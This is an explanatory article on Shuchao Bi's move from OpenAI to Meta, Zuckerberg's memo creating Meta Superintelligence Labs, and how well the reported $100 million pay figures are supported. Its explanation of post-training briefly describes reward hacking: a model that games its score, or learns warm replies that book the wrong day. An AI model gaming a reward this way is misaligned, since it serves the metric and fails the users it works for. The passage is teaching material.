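# Shuchao Bi's move from OpenAI to Meta and Zuckerberg's June 2025 hiring memo

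## Who Shuchao Bi is and why Meta was hiring

Shuchao Bi is an AI researcher who led post-training for multimodal models at OpenAI before joining Meta in late June 2025. Multimodal models handle images, sound or video as well as text. Post-training is the later part of building a model, in which developers turn a general predictor of text and media into something that can hold a conversation or carry out a task. Meta was then hiring people with these skills from its rivals. Many press accounts name Bi, usually in a list.

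On Friday 27 June 2025, Meta signed Bi and three OpenAI colleagues, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. The date comes from a Bloomberg report, carried by Fortune, that cited unnamed people with knowledge of the hires. The Information, a technology news site, broke the news on Saturday 28 June, citing one person familiar with the hiring, and Bloomberg followed later that day. On Monday 30 June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent staff a memo creating a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). "Superintelligence" is a loose term for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The memo named eleven new researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Bi (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*).

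Bi appears to have given no public reason for the move. None of the four researchers answered Bloomberg's requests for comment, and Meta declined to comment. On 29 June The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, wrote that there were no details about the circumstances of the move or the four researchers' future roles. Any motive suggested elsewhere, especially money, is an inference from what Meta was offering at the time.

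### Bi's career and views

Fifteen days before signing with Meta, Bi gave a public lecture in New York as an OpenAI researcher. The biography on the event page, Columbia Engineering's *Distinguished Lecture* (2025), is probably close to Bi's own account, since speakers usually supply these texts. It lists eleven years at Google, where Bi co-founded YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, and led the group responsible for its algorithms. It then describes Bi's work at OpenAI, which focused on multimodal models and reinforcement learning. Columbia Engineering's write-up of the talk, *Exploring the Past — and Future — of AI*, reports that Zhou Yu, a Columbia computer scientist, introduced Bi as a former classmate at Zhejiang University in China.

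The more precise dates come from a weaker source, the unofficial online encyclopedia IQ.wiki. According to its entry *Shuchao Bi*, Bi studied mathematics at Zhejiang and then took a master's in statistics and a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, with internships in quantitative finance at Bloomberg and Credit Suisse. Bi joined Google in 2013 to build models for its advertising business, moved to YouTube in 2019, and went to OpenAI in May 2024 as head of post-training for multimodal models. These dates fit the eleven years in the Columbia biography. But the same entry puts the launch of MSL in June 2024, a year too early, and the Columbia biography doesn't mention a doctorate, so the doctorate especially needs a better source.

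If the dates hold, Bi had been at OpenAI for only about thirteen months and had spent most of his career on advertising and recommendation. That background is relevant to post-training. Engineers improve a video feed using records of what viewers watch to the end and what they swipe away, and they have to decide which of those signals shows that a viewer is being well served. Post-training teams face much the same problem with different signals.

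In the Columbia lecture, Bi credited the field's leaps in performance to computing power and data more than to hand-coded knowledge. Bi argued that data was now the weak point: "The scaling laws aren't failing, the data is." Scaling laws describe the regular gains that models show as developers add computing power and data. Bi called for data better matched to what is useful and for more efficient learning algorithms. Bi also saw reinforcement learning and exploration as the route to models that adapt to new tasks, and much of the work described in the lecture is post-training.

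### From a pre-trained model to an assistant

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest stage. Developers gather an enormous dataset from the web and train the model to predict the next word. The computer scientist Ali Farhadi, in another lecture that Columbia Engineering wrote up, attributed the success of language models to those ingredients and to the discovery that larger systems often gain new capabilities. A multimodal model also trains on sound, images or video. After pre-training, a model contains a great deal of knowledge but hasn't been trained to answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce three more, because questions often follow one another on web pages.

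Suppose a driver tells a voice assistant, "Move my three o'clock with Dana to Thursday, no, sorry, Friday." A pre-trained model might simply continue in the driver's voice. To make it respond as an assistant, developers first train it to imitate good responses that people have written or recorded for thousands of requests. In this case, a good response is short and names Friday. In a multimodal team, the post-training lead or people who report to the lead decide whether the assistant should also ask for confirmation before changing the calendar, how many recordings should have road noise or a strong accent, and how often speakers should correct themselves halfway through.

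Imitation is limited by the examples available, so developers also need a reward signal, a score for responses that nobody wrote in advance. One way to get it is to play two replies to human raters and ask which is better. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply. The difference between two scores usually represents how likely a rater is to prefer one reply to the other, so a reply that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73 per cent of the time.

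Another way is to use a program to check the outcome, such as whether the meeting was booked for Friday at three. Such checks are easy to run, and a pleasant voice is unlikely to sway the result, but they don't measure whether the voice sounded curt. The lead has to decide how much each kind of score should count. If raters like a warm voice and their score counts for too much, a warm reply that books Thursday will score higher than a flat one that correctly books Friday, and further training will produce more warm replies that get the day wrong.

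Reinforcement learning uses the score to adjust the model. In one common version, the model produces, say, eight replies to the driver's request. The training software scores each one and adjusts the model so that replies above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. It repeats this over many requests. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its starting version, because a model trained only to raise its score tends to develop odd ways of doing so.

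The method's uses have expanded quickly. *Effectively Scaling Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Wu, 2025), a talk by a Tsinghua University researcher, described a progression from human feedback for ChatGPT, to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to agents, which carry out tasks. The driver's request involves some of each, because the reply has to sound right and the model has to work out that "no, sorry" cancels Thursday and then update the calendar.

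Training a model hard on one skill can weaken others. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as a standard way to post-train language and vision-language models, but raises the concern that models forget general capabilities in the process. An assistant trained for weeks on calendar requests may get worse at describing a photograph. So the lead also decides the mix of tasks, how much computing power each gets, and when to stop.

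The team then checks whether this worked by testing the assistant on requests kept out of training, such as ones involving two contacts called Dana, a crying child in the back seat, or a Friday that is a public holiday. If the results are poor, the team revises the examples or the reward. If they are mixed, someone has to judge whether the gain in one ability justifies the loss in another. Much of that judgement probably comes from having seen earlier training runs go wrong, which would help explain why a company would prefer to hire people with that experience rather than rely on their papers.

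IQ.wiki describes Bi's job at OpenAI as covering the same areas: learning from human feedback, reward modelling and evaluation, and reasoning across image, video and audio. No public account shows which decisions Bi made personally, and a lead's work is hard to separate from the team's.

### Meta in spring 2025

Meta had money and computing power, but its models had fallen behind. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, the latest of its openly downloadable models, to a lukewarm reception. Ha (2025) noted in *Meta reportedly hires four more researchers from OpenAI* that the June hiring spree came after Meta's models reportedly performed worse than Zuckerberg had hoped. Meta had also previewed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and then delayed it. It had no reasoning model to compete with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

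Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, gave the fullest explanation from inside the company a year later, in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. He said that while a lab builds a base model, some of its people work on an incremental improvement and others look for entirely new approaches. By his account, Meta had moved all of its work on future models into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". This left no exploratory work to draw on for Llama 4, and Meta was behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each input.

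Bosworth had some reason to tell a story in which planning was to blame and the later spending looked like the obvious remedy. Still, executives do not often volunteer that their company's main model was already behind on the important techniques of the day when it was released, and the admission matches what reporters were writing in 2025.

Meta had also lost AI staff over the previous year, Fortune (2025) reported on 10 June. Three researchers had left to found Yutori, a start-up that works on AI agents. Damien Sereni, who led Meta's team on PyTorch, the software framework beneath most large language models, had also gone. Boris Cherny had moved to Anthropic, where he created its coding agent, Claude Code. These few examples don't establish a rate of loss, and every large company loses some staff, but Cherny's case shows how much a single departure can matter.

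Meta's biggest move that June was a deal with Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake, which valued Scale at about $29 billion, and to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its superintelligence effort. Data-labelling companies pay people to write example answers and judge models' output, so Wang came from the business that supplies data for post-training. He was not a computer scientist, though, and Goldman warned at the time that Meta's own AI scientists might not welcome the choice.

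Zuckerberg and Wang told their version of how this came about in October 2026, on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarizes their account. Shortly after Llama 4 launched in April 2025, Zuckerberg began asking for advice, and Wang got a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call. Zuckerberg recalled that they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent a long note on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

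Zuckerberg recalled that Wang's note began by arguing that a lab does not need many people, because "talent density is the thing that matters". Wang next listed a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was unhappy with Meta's course with Llama 4 and was ready to rebuild the team, which meant finding someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

The two men gave this account eighteen months later, with a new model to promote, and people tend to remember good advice as clearer than it was. Fortune reported in June 2025 that they had begun spending more time together that April, which supports the timing of Wang's note but not its contents. Meta's subsequent pursuit of a few specific researchers is better evidence for the contents. The four who signed on 27 June followed four others from OpenAI whose hiring the press had reported only days before.

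The hires also fit Meta's gaps. Yu had led OpenAI's Perception team, and The Decoder credited the four with work on GPT-4.1, o1 and o3 as well as on multimodal post-training. Bosworth later said Meta lagged in reasoning. Zuckerberg said in *Muse Wonder*, on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), that Wang had focused on multimodal work from the beginning because it matters disproportionately for what people do with Meta's services. Hindsight may have shaped that recollection too, but Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes the new division's first model, from April 2026, as a multimodal reasoning model.

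Cheng Lu, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote in a since-deleted post that few people outside the company knew how talented the four were. Lu called their departure a "huge loss" and expressed disappointment that OpenAI's leadership had not kept them.

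## What Zuckerberg's memo says and leaves out

Zuckerberg's memo of Monday 30 June introduced the four to Meta's staff, along with seven other researchers, and credited each with particular models or skills. Fortune published the full text, obtained by Sharon Goldman. CNBC also published the full text, as Shibu (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. CNBC's copy is useful as a check on Fortune's, because Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI to help draft its article. The blogger M.G. Siegler reproduced the list of hires from CNBC's copy, and the entry for Bi matches Fortune's word for word.

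A month later, Zuckerberg repeated most of the plan to investors, according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). The memo is therefore good first-hand evidence of what Meta intended. But Zuckerberg was also trying to persuade his readers, including staff who had just seen outsiders put in charge, and he probably expected the memo to leak to researchers he still hoped to hire. He therefore had strong reason to describe the new arrivals generously.

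### The aim and the new division

Zuckerberg began by writing that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta's vision was "personal superintelligence for everyone". He didn't explain what would make it personal. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter Meta published on 30 July, he wrote that such a system would know its users well and help them pursue their own goals, partly through devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He wrote that others in the industry instead wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

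The new division, MSL, combined FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group, with the company's AI product teams and the teams that built its Llama models. Zuckerberg also added a new lab, which Meta later called TBD Lab, to develop the next generation of models.

Wang would lead all of MSL as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg called him "the most impressive founder of his generation" and wrote that Scale AI had been involved in developing almost all the industry's leading models. Nat Friedman, who had run the code-hosting company GitHub and then an AI investment firm, would partner with Wang and head AI products and applied research. Friedman had already spent a year on an advisory group at Meta. Zuckerberg wrote that Friedman would work with "Connor", whose surname the memo doesn't give, "to define his role going forward". It is unclear whether "his" refers to Friedman or Connor.

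### The eleven hires

Zuckerberg listed the researchers in alphabetical order by surname, so the order implies no ranking.

| Researcher | Former employer | Speciality credited in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | RL on chain of thought (the steps a model writes out before it answers); o-series reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | Multimodal post-training; GPT-4o voice mode and o4-mini |
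| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | Image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | Work on several GPT and o-series models; reasoning for Operator, a web-browsing agent |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference (running a trained model) |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pre-training for Gemini; reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | Post-training; GPT-4o, o3 and several smaller models |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for Maya, a voice assistant |
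| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | Perception; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Synthetic data (training examples that models generate); ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3 |

Seven of the eleven hires came from OpenAI. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. Goldman left out Sesame, presumably because Zuckerberg introduced Schalkwyk as a former Google Fellow.

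The number of hires who worked on post-training depends on how broadly the term is defined. Only the entries for Bi, Ren and Sun use it. But post-training includes reinforcement learning (RL), the method behind reasoning models. When it launched o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased the computing power for this kind of training by another factor of about ten. Counting entries that mention RL or reasoning adds Bansal, Lin and Rae, for a total of six. Yu and Zhao could bring the total to eight, since Zuckerberg credited both with o3. The entries for the other three, Chang, Pobar and Schalkwyk, concern image generation, inference and voice.

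Six is probably the fairest figure, because the count of three depends on whether Zuckerberg happened to use a particular term and the count of eight includes people for models they built with hundreds of colleagues. Lin's inclusion among the six is the least certain, because the "reasoning stack" of an agent like Operator may be mostly ordinary software.

Only Rae's entry mentions pre-training, and it also mentions reasoning. A looser definition would raise this number too, because GPT-4, which Zuckerberg credited to Zhao, and GPT-4.5, which he credited to Lin, both required very large pre-training runs. The memo doesn't specify which part of the work either of them did. Still, Zuckerberg advertised experience in post-training and reasoning more often than experience in pre-training, which fits Meta's lag in reasoning. The list is much weaker evidence of what Meta wanted each person to do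 next.

### Checking the credits given to Bi

Zuckerberg called Bi "co-creator of GPT-4o voice mode and o4-mini". OpenAI publishes the names of people who contribute to its models, so outsiders can partly check this.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities and risks, does not list Bi in its credits. The credits are detailed, with headings ranging from the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, to the handling of interruptions in speech. They name Alexander Kirillov as lead for multimodal post-training, and Kirillov, James Betker and Yu Zhang as leads for audio post-training. They also include the four other hires whom Zuckerberg credited with work on GPT-4o. Yu is one of the leads for visual perception, and Chang, Lin and Ren are core contributors.

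Bi may be absent from the credits because he joined OpenAI around the time they were compiled. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) announced the model on 13 May 2024, and IQ.wiki, the only available source for Bi's start date, says he started that month. The system card is from August, but its credits have headings for the launch blog post and the demos, so OpenAI probably compiled them for the May announcement.

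Work on the voice mode continued after that. OpenAI had outside testers probe the model until late June, using the voice mode in its iPhone app for the last phase, and the card mentions a limited early release. OpenAI's job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist* lists Advanced Voice Mode among the multimodal post-training team's projects, along with reinforcement learning that uses a lot of computing power. So Bi may well have led work that improved the voice mode after launch without helping to create the original GPT-4o.

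Yi Shen, another former OpenAI researcher, also claims on a personal website to have "led or co-led" the research for Advanced Voice Mode. Both accounts can be true, since a speech model needs people to lead work in areas such as data, training and evaluation.

The credit for o4-mini has better support, although the evidence is thin. Bi is among the contributors that OpenAI named when it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. But that list has just under 400 names in alphabetical order, covers both models and gives no roles. It also includes Bansal, Lin, Ren, Yu and Zhao, so six of the seven hires from OpenAI are on it. In the memo, Zuckerberg explicitly called Bi, Ren and Yu co-creators of o4-mini. He also credited Zhao with "all mini models" and Bansal with the o-series, so he in effect credited five people with co-creating o4-mini.

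"Co-creator" has no agreed meaning in such a large project. It could describe someone who proposed the central method, ran one of a dozen essential teams, or did good work for a few months near the end. OpenAI sorted its researchers by importance for an earlier reasoning model, o1, with 21 "Foundational Contributors" at the top. Bansal, Ren and Zhao are in that group, which strongly supports Zuckerberg's description of Bansal as a pioneer. Yu appears lower down as a "Contributor". Bi is not listed, so The Decoder's description of the four June hires as having worked on o1 seems to fit only three of them. No comparable ranking exists for o4-mini, so the size of Bi's part in it is unknown.

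### Llama, the frontier and Meta's advantages

After listing the hires, Zuckerberg wrote that he was excited about the progress planned for Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and that Meta was committed to building out these models, which powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. He was probably trying to reassure the Llama teams, since Jackson mentioned rumours that Meta was considering investing less in their models.

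At the same time, a "small talent-dense effort" would begin research on the next generation, "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". The phrase echoes advice that Zuckerberg later attributed to Wang's note. He had spent months meeting people at Meta, other labs and start-ups to assemble the founding group, and he wrote that he would ask several existing staff to join it. Meta's most ambitious work would probably happen in a lab that the rest of its AI staff weren't part of.

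The target is hard to test because Zuckerberg gave no benchmark, named no rival to match and set a loose deadline. Read plainly, "the next year or so" points to the second half of 2026 at the latest. On the July call he went slightly further, saying Meta's next models would "push the frontier" within the same period, which suggests moving ahead of rivals instead of catching up with them. He also reported good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2.

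Zuckerberg then gave four reasons why Meta was "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world". Its business could pay for much more computing power than smaller labs could, it had more experience with products that reach billions of people, it led in AI glasses, and its structure let it act with more conviction. He didn't explain the last point, but he probably meant his control of Meta's shareholder votes, which makes it hard for investors to stop an expensive bet.

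Meta planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centres in 2025, according to Fortune, compared with total capital spending of $28 billion in 2023. But Zuckerberg compared Meta only with "smaller labs". Goldman pointed out that Microsoft and Google were also spending tens of billions of dollars, and that OpenAI intended to invest $500 billion with partners in the coming years. Google also has products with billions of users. Zuckerberg's argument works fairly well against Anthropic, less well against OpenAI and hardly at all against Google, except perhaps on glasses.

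### What the memo omits

The list of hires was incomplete. Jackson noted that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had left OpenAI's Zurich office together for Meta the week before, but Zuckerberg didn't mention them. Counting them, Meta had recently hired at least ten people from OpenAI, and six of the fourteen hires had post-training or reasoning experience, or more if any of the three did. Zuckerberg also left out Daniel Gross, Friedman's business partner and the chief executive of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, although Gurman and Wagner (2025) had reported for Bloomberg two days earlier that Gross was on his way to Meta.

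Zuckerberg gave no reason for these gaps. He said the eleven were joining that day or had joined in recent weeks, and he promised more arrivals soon, so the others may not have started yet. Any count based on the memo includes only the people Zuckerberg chose to present that Monday, and the full group may have had a different mix of skills.

Zuckerberg did not mention pay in the memo, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the sums the press was reporting. On the July call, he told investors that people were excited to join because Meta had everything needed to build leading models and deliver them to billions of people, and he promised recruits "unparalleled compute". Researchers do need computing power to test their ideas, but a chief executive speaking to investors was unlikely to name money as the main attraction.

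Zuckerberg didn't explain in the memo what any of the eleven researchers would do at Meta, or specify which of them would belong to the new lab. Their entries cover only past work. It is reasonable to guess that Bi would work on multimodal post-training again, but the memo doesn't confirm it.

The memo listed Zhao as one of eleven hires and did not mention a leading role. Less than four weeks later, Zuckerberg named Zhao chief scientist of the superintelligence group, reporting to Wang. In the announcement, quoted in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had "co-founded the new lab" and had been its lead scientist "from day one", and that the appointment merely formalized this role.

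Other reporting makes that account look incomplete. Wagner wrote that Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months, and Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* took the choice of a June hire as a sign that the search had gone badly. In August, the Financial Times article *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025) reported that Zhao had threatened to quit within days of arriving and had signed paperwork to return to OpenAI. Zhao was made chief scientist shortly afterwards, according to four people familiar with the matter.

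Zhao may have guided the lab's research informally from the start and still needed the title as a reason to stay. But the memo does not call him a co-founder. Zuckerberg may have already regarded him as one on 30 June and left that out of a memo written to introduce the lab and its people, or he may have come to that view later, in which case the announcement revised the account of the lab's first weeks.

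Zuckerberg also didn't mention the risks of superintelligence in the memo, and none of its eleven entries credits anyone with safety work. The credits for GPT-4o and o1 both have separate safety sections. A memo about a reorganization doesn't have to cover everything, and the omission isn't evidence that Meta had no safety staff, but Zuckerberg did mention glasses and wearables. In his public letter a month later, he wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In the memo, he hadn't told staff whether the new lab's models would be free to download, as Llama was.

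## What was reported about pay and how well it is supported

No outlet appears to have published a sourced pay figure for Bi. In August 2025, Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* listed Meta's prominent AI recruits and the sums that other outlets had reported for some of them. It mentions Bi in the entry on Zhao but gives no sum for Bi. The headline figures of $100 million and more can't be attributed to Bi because they concern other people or nobody in particular. They came from a rival chief executive, unnamed sources and, in one case, a guess.

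Meta is unlikely to settle the matter, because US rules require a listed company to publish what it pays its top executives but not its researchers. Meta's best-paid executive in 2024, the chief operating officer Javier Olivan, received $25.5 million, and the median employee received $417,400, according to Gerut (2025), in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*. In July, Fortune (2025) reported pay of between $305,000 and $581,000 a year for research scientists at Meta. A researcher paid $100 million in a single year would have earned about four times as much as Olivan.

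### Altman's claim

The $100 million figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 17 June 2025, ten days before Bi signed with Meta, Altman said on his brother Jack's podcast, Uncapped, that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team". He mentioned "$100 million signing bonuses", as CNN (2025) reported, and added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. Meta did not immediately respond to CNN.

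Altman probably knew a lot about the offers, since employees often show their employer outside offers. But he had reasons to exaggerate. A commenter on X suggested that he had picked the number to make anyone with a smaller offer feel that Meta was lowballing them. Lucas Beyer, one of the three Zurich researchers who left OpenAI for Meta that month, replied, "Yes, it was a brilliant move, gotta give him that."

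Altman's wording was also loose. In the fuller quotation that Gerut gives, he followed the signing bonuses with "more than that comp per year". Taken literally, that means $100 million on signing plus over $100 million a year, or more than $500 million over four years. No other report of Meta's offers to OpenAI staff comes close to that. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) more cautiously described bonuses "as high as" $100 million, treating the number as a ceiling. Altman's remark is decent evidence that Meta was making some very large offers, but we can't reliably infer from it how large they were or how many people got one.

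### Replies from Meta and from a recruit

Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered Altman at a company-wide meeting on 26 June. A recording or account of the meeting leaked to the technology news site The Verge, which published *Meta says it's winning the talent war with OpenAI*. "Sam is just being dishonest here," Bosworth said. He objected to the suggestion that Meta was making such offers to everyone, and said they went to a "very, very small number of people" in senior roles. "Look, you guys, the market's hot," he said. "It's not that hot." He also complained that Altman had left out OpenAI's counter-offers.

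Bosworth disputed how many people got the offers and what form the money took, but he largely conceded the amount. Press coverage often presented his response as a flat denial. Shibu (2025), in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*, wrote that Bosworth had refuted the claim. According to *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, Bosworth told staff the terms weren't a sign-on bonus but "all these different things". According to WIRED, as summarized in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, he said Meta had offered some new hires $100 million as total compensation. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, complained that people had misrepresented the packages.

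Bosworth had reason to play the offers down, because he was speaking to thousands of employees who earned a tiny fraction of such sums and might have wondered why. His admission that a few people had such offers is therefore more credible than his assurance that very few did. He also didn't say what he meant by a leadership role. Bi had led a team at OpenAI, but the memo four days later gave him no leading role at Meta, so it is unclear whether Bosworth's description covers him.

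Beyer is the only recruit in these reports who publicly denied the figure. On the day of Bosworth's meeting, he confirmed that he and his two Zurich colleagues were joining Meta, and called the $100 million "fake news". Axios described the figure he denied as a sign-on bonus, while Gerut described it as a level of compensation. If he was denying only a bonus, his package could still be worth that much over several years. His denial is the most direct evidence about any individual's pay because he knew his own terms, but he gave no alternative figure, and his denial doesn't cover the researchers who signed the next day.

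### A bonus and a package

An example with invented numbers helps explain the dispute between Altman and Bosworth. Suppose a researcher gets a $100 million signing bonus. The company pays it at the start, perhaps on the condition that the researcher repay some of it if they leave early.

A second researcher gets a pay package that the press would also report as $100 million. It consists of a $10 million signing bonus, a salary of $500,000 a year for four years, and $88 million in Meta shares, earned in four equal yearly parts. After one year, the researcher has received $32.5 million, and leaving then would usually mean giving up the other $67.5 million. If the share price fell by a quarter before any shares arrived and stayed there, the package would be worth $78 million.

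A journalist could accurately call either one a $100 million offer, but the second resembles what technology companies normally give senior people. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* called a four-year package of about that size for a very senior leader "not inconceivable". In *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, the blogger Siegler listed exaggeration, conflation and "directional accuracy" among the possible explanations, and thought there were enough data points to work out the likely truth. Conflation seems the best explanation, because both men could then be roughly right about the money, with Altman wrong about its form and perhaps about how common it was.

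### Packages reported by unnamed sources

WIRED reported the largest general figure, up to $300 million over four years. According to The Decoder's summary of the WIRED article, Meta had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI employees, mainly for leadership roles in the superintelligence team, and recruits would own some of the stock immediately. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) repeated the figure and said total compensation could top $100 million in the first year.

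Immediate vesting weakens Bosworth's distinction, because shares that a recruit owns on arrival and can sell are nearly as good as a cash bonus. The Verge also reported, in *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, that some of the OpenAI researchers who joined had received large signing bonuses as well as equity, but it didn't name them. An offer is also different from a contract, and the ten or so people in WIRED's report may not be the ten or so who moved.

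Ruoming Pang's package is the best-supported figure for a named person, though it rests on unnamed sources. Pang had run the team that built Apple's foundation models, the large general models that a company's AI products are built on. Bloomberg reported that Meta agreed to pay Pang $200 million over several years, more than Apple pays anyone except its chief executive, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The report concerns an agreed deal and Pang had held a senior post, so it fits Bosworth's account of a premium for leaders. Pang joined Meta after the memo, so the figure is weak evidence of what Meta paid the researchers on Zuckerberg's list.

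The largest reported sum comes from The Wall Street Journal, which said Zuckerberg offered Andrew Tulloch a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and had earlier spent almost twelve years at Meta. Boss Hunting, an Australian lifestyle site, quoted the Journal as saying that the total assumed "top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance". Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the stock rising.

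The second half of Stone's reply is close to what the Journal had written, since the Journal's total already assumed a rising share price. The first half is hard to assess because Stone didn't identify what was inaccurate. Later accounts dropped some of the conditions. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* described a package with "bonuses worth $1.5 billion", which gives the most optimistic value of the whole offer as the value of the bonuses alone.

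Tulloch also turned that offer down. He joined Meta a few months later, but the value of the deal he accepted doesn't seem to be public. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) described him as one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry but gave no amount. Tulloch left after less than a year, so even a six-year deal on the reported scale would probably have paid him only a small part of its total.

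### What Meta's accounts can reveal

Meta doesn't publish the cost of its AI researchers, but it has repeatedly told investors that they are expensive. In its results for the second quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) forecast that staff pay would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told analysts on the July call that the company already expected some of this growth to come "from the AI talent that we're hiring this year". The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reported that Meta again cited "particularly AI talent" in its October forecast.

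Executives have little reason to report false costs to investors, so these statements are stronger evidence than anything said on a podcast or at a staff meeting, but they are much less specific. The closest measure is Meta's spending on share-based pay, the stock it gives to employees at every level. This rose from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025, according to its full-year results (Meta, 2026).

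Most of that rise came after the hiring spree began. Share-based pay was about 10 per cent higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, and about 34 per cent (roughly $2.9 billion) higher in the second half, based on subtracting the half-year figures from the annual ones. The timing fits a burst of expensive hiring, and Business Chief's *Meta's Profit Surge* (2026) reported that on the January call Li linked higher pay costs to new technical staff. But Meta's total headcount also grew by 6 per cent over the year, and the accounts don't separate new researchers from everyone else.

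If Meta had promised each of the eleven people on Zuckerberg's list $100 million over four years, which nobody has reported, the total would be $1.1 billion. That is about 1.5 per cent of the $72.2 billion Meta spent on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. Spread evenly, it would cost $275 million a year, or about 0.4 per cent of Meta's 2025 capital spending.

The same hypothetical packages would have added about $138 million to Meta's costs in the second half of 2025. Even if all of that were stock, it would be less than a twentieth of the increase in share-based pay. The accounts therefore could not confirm or rule out the sums reported in the press unless Meta had paid them to a great many people.

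The comparison does help explain why Meta might have thought such offers worthwhile. The researchers would decide how to use computers that cost far more than they did, and a failed training run would waste money spent on computing as well as on pay. By Wang's account, which Witman reported, Li warned him in late 2025 that if the new model didn't work, the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta has since raised its spending plans, and in July 2026 it expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year (Meta, 2026).

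However, the illustration leaves out the effect on other people's pay. A company that gives a new hire $100 million may have to pay its existing researchers more to keep them, and rivals may raise pay in response. That added cost could easily exceed the packages themselves, and nobody outside Meta can calculate it.

Meta's more recent accounts are harder to use as evidence of researchers' pay. Its expenses rose 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and Li again mentioned AI hires. But she also cited $1.2 billion in severance costs after Meta laid off 8,000 people in May, and $2.4 billion for legal proceedings, AdExchanger reported. Meta (2026) reported that costs rose 68 per cent in the third quarter, to $51.6 billion. An $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states reduced profits that quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit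 profit amid AI race* (2026), so the jump in costs is a very poor measure of what Meta spent on researchers.

### How a general figure became a personal one

By the end of June 2025, the "$100 million bonus" was a meme on social media. Much of the press covered the hiring like a sports transfer window. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), in a story from The Washington Post, described graphics that the technology podcast TBPN had posted in the style of baseball cards, with researchers' faces and the word "TRADED". The story also compared a $100 million bonus with the $17.1 million median pay of chief executives at large US companies. Axios compared Meta's offers with star athletes' pay, and Boss Hunting mentioned the footballer Kylian Mbappé.

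As in football, a few people with scarce skills can command enormous pay, and fans of the field follow their moves. But a football transfer fee goes to the selling club, while OpenAI received nothing when its researchers left, and they were free to leave again. The comparison also encourages readers to expect a pay figure beside every name, although reporters had almost none to give.

Some articles put Altman's $100 million figure next to particular hires without explicitly linking the two. Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, wrote that Altman appeared to be at least partly wrong that Meta's $100 million offers had failed, and then turned to Bloomberg's report on the latest hires. Fortune's article on the memo cited Altman's claim of signing bonuses of up to $100 million and introduced the eleven researchers in the next sentence. Neither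 article gave a figure for Bi, but a hurried reader could easily assume that the $100 million applied to Bi.

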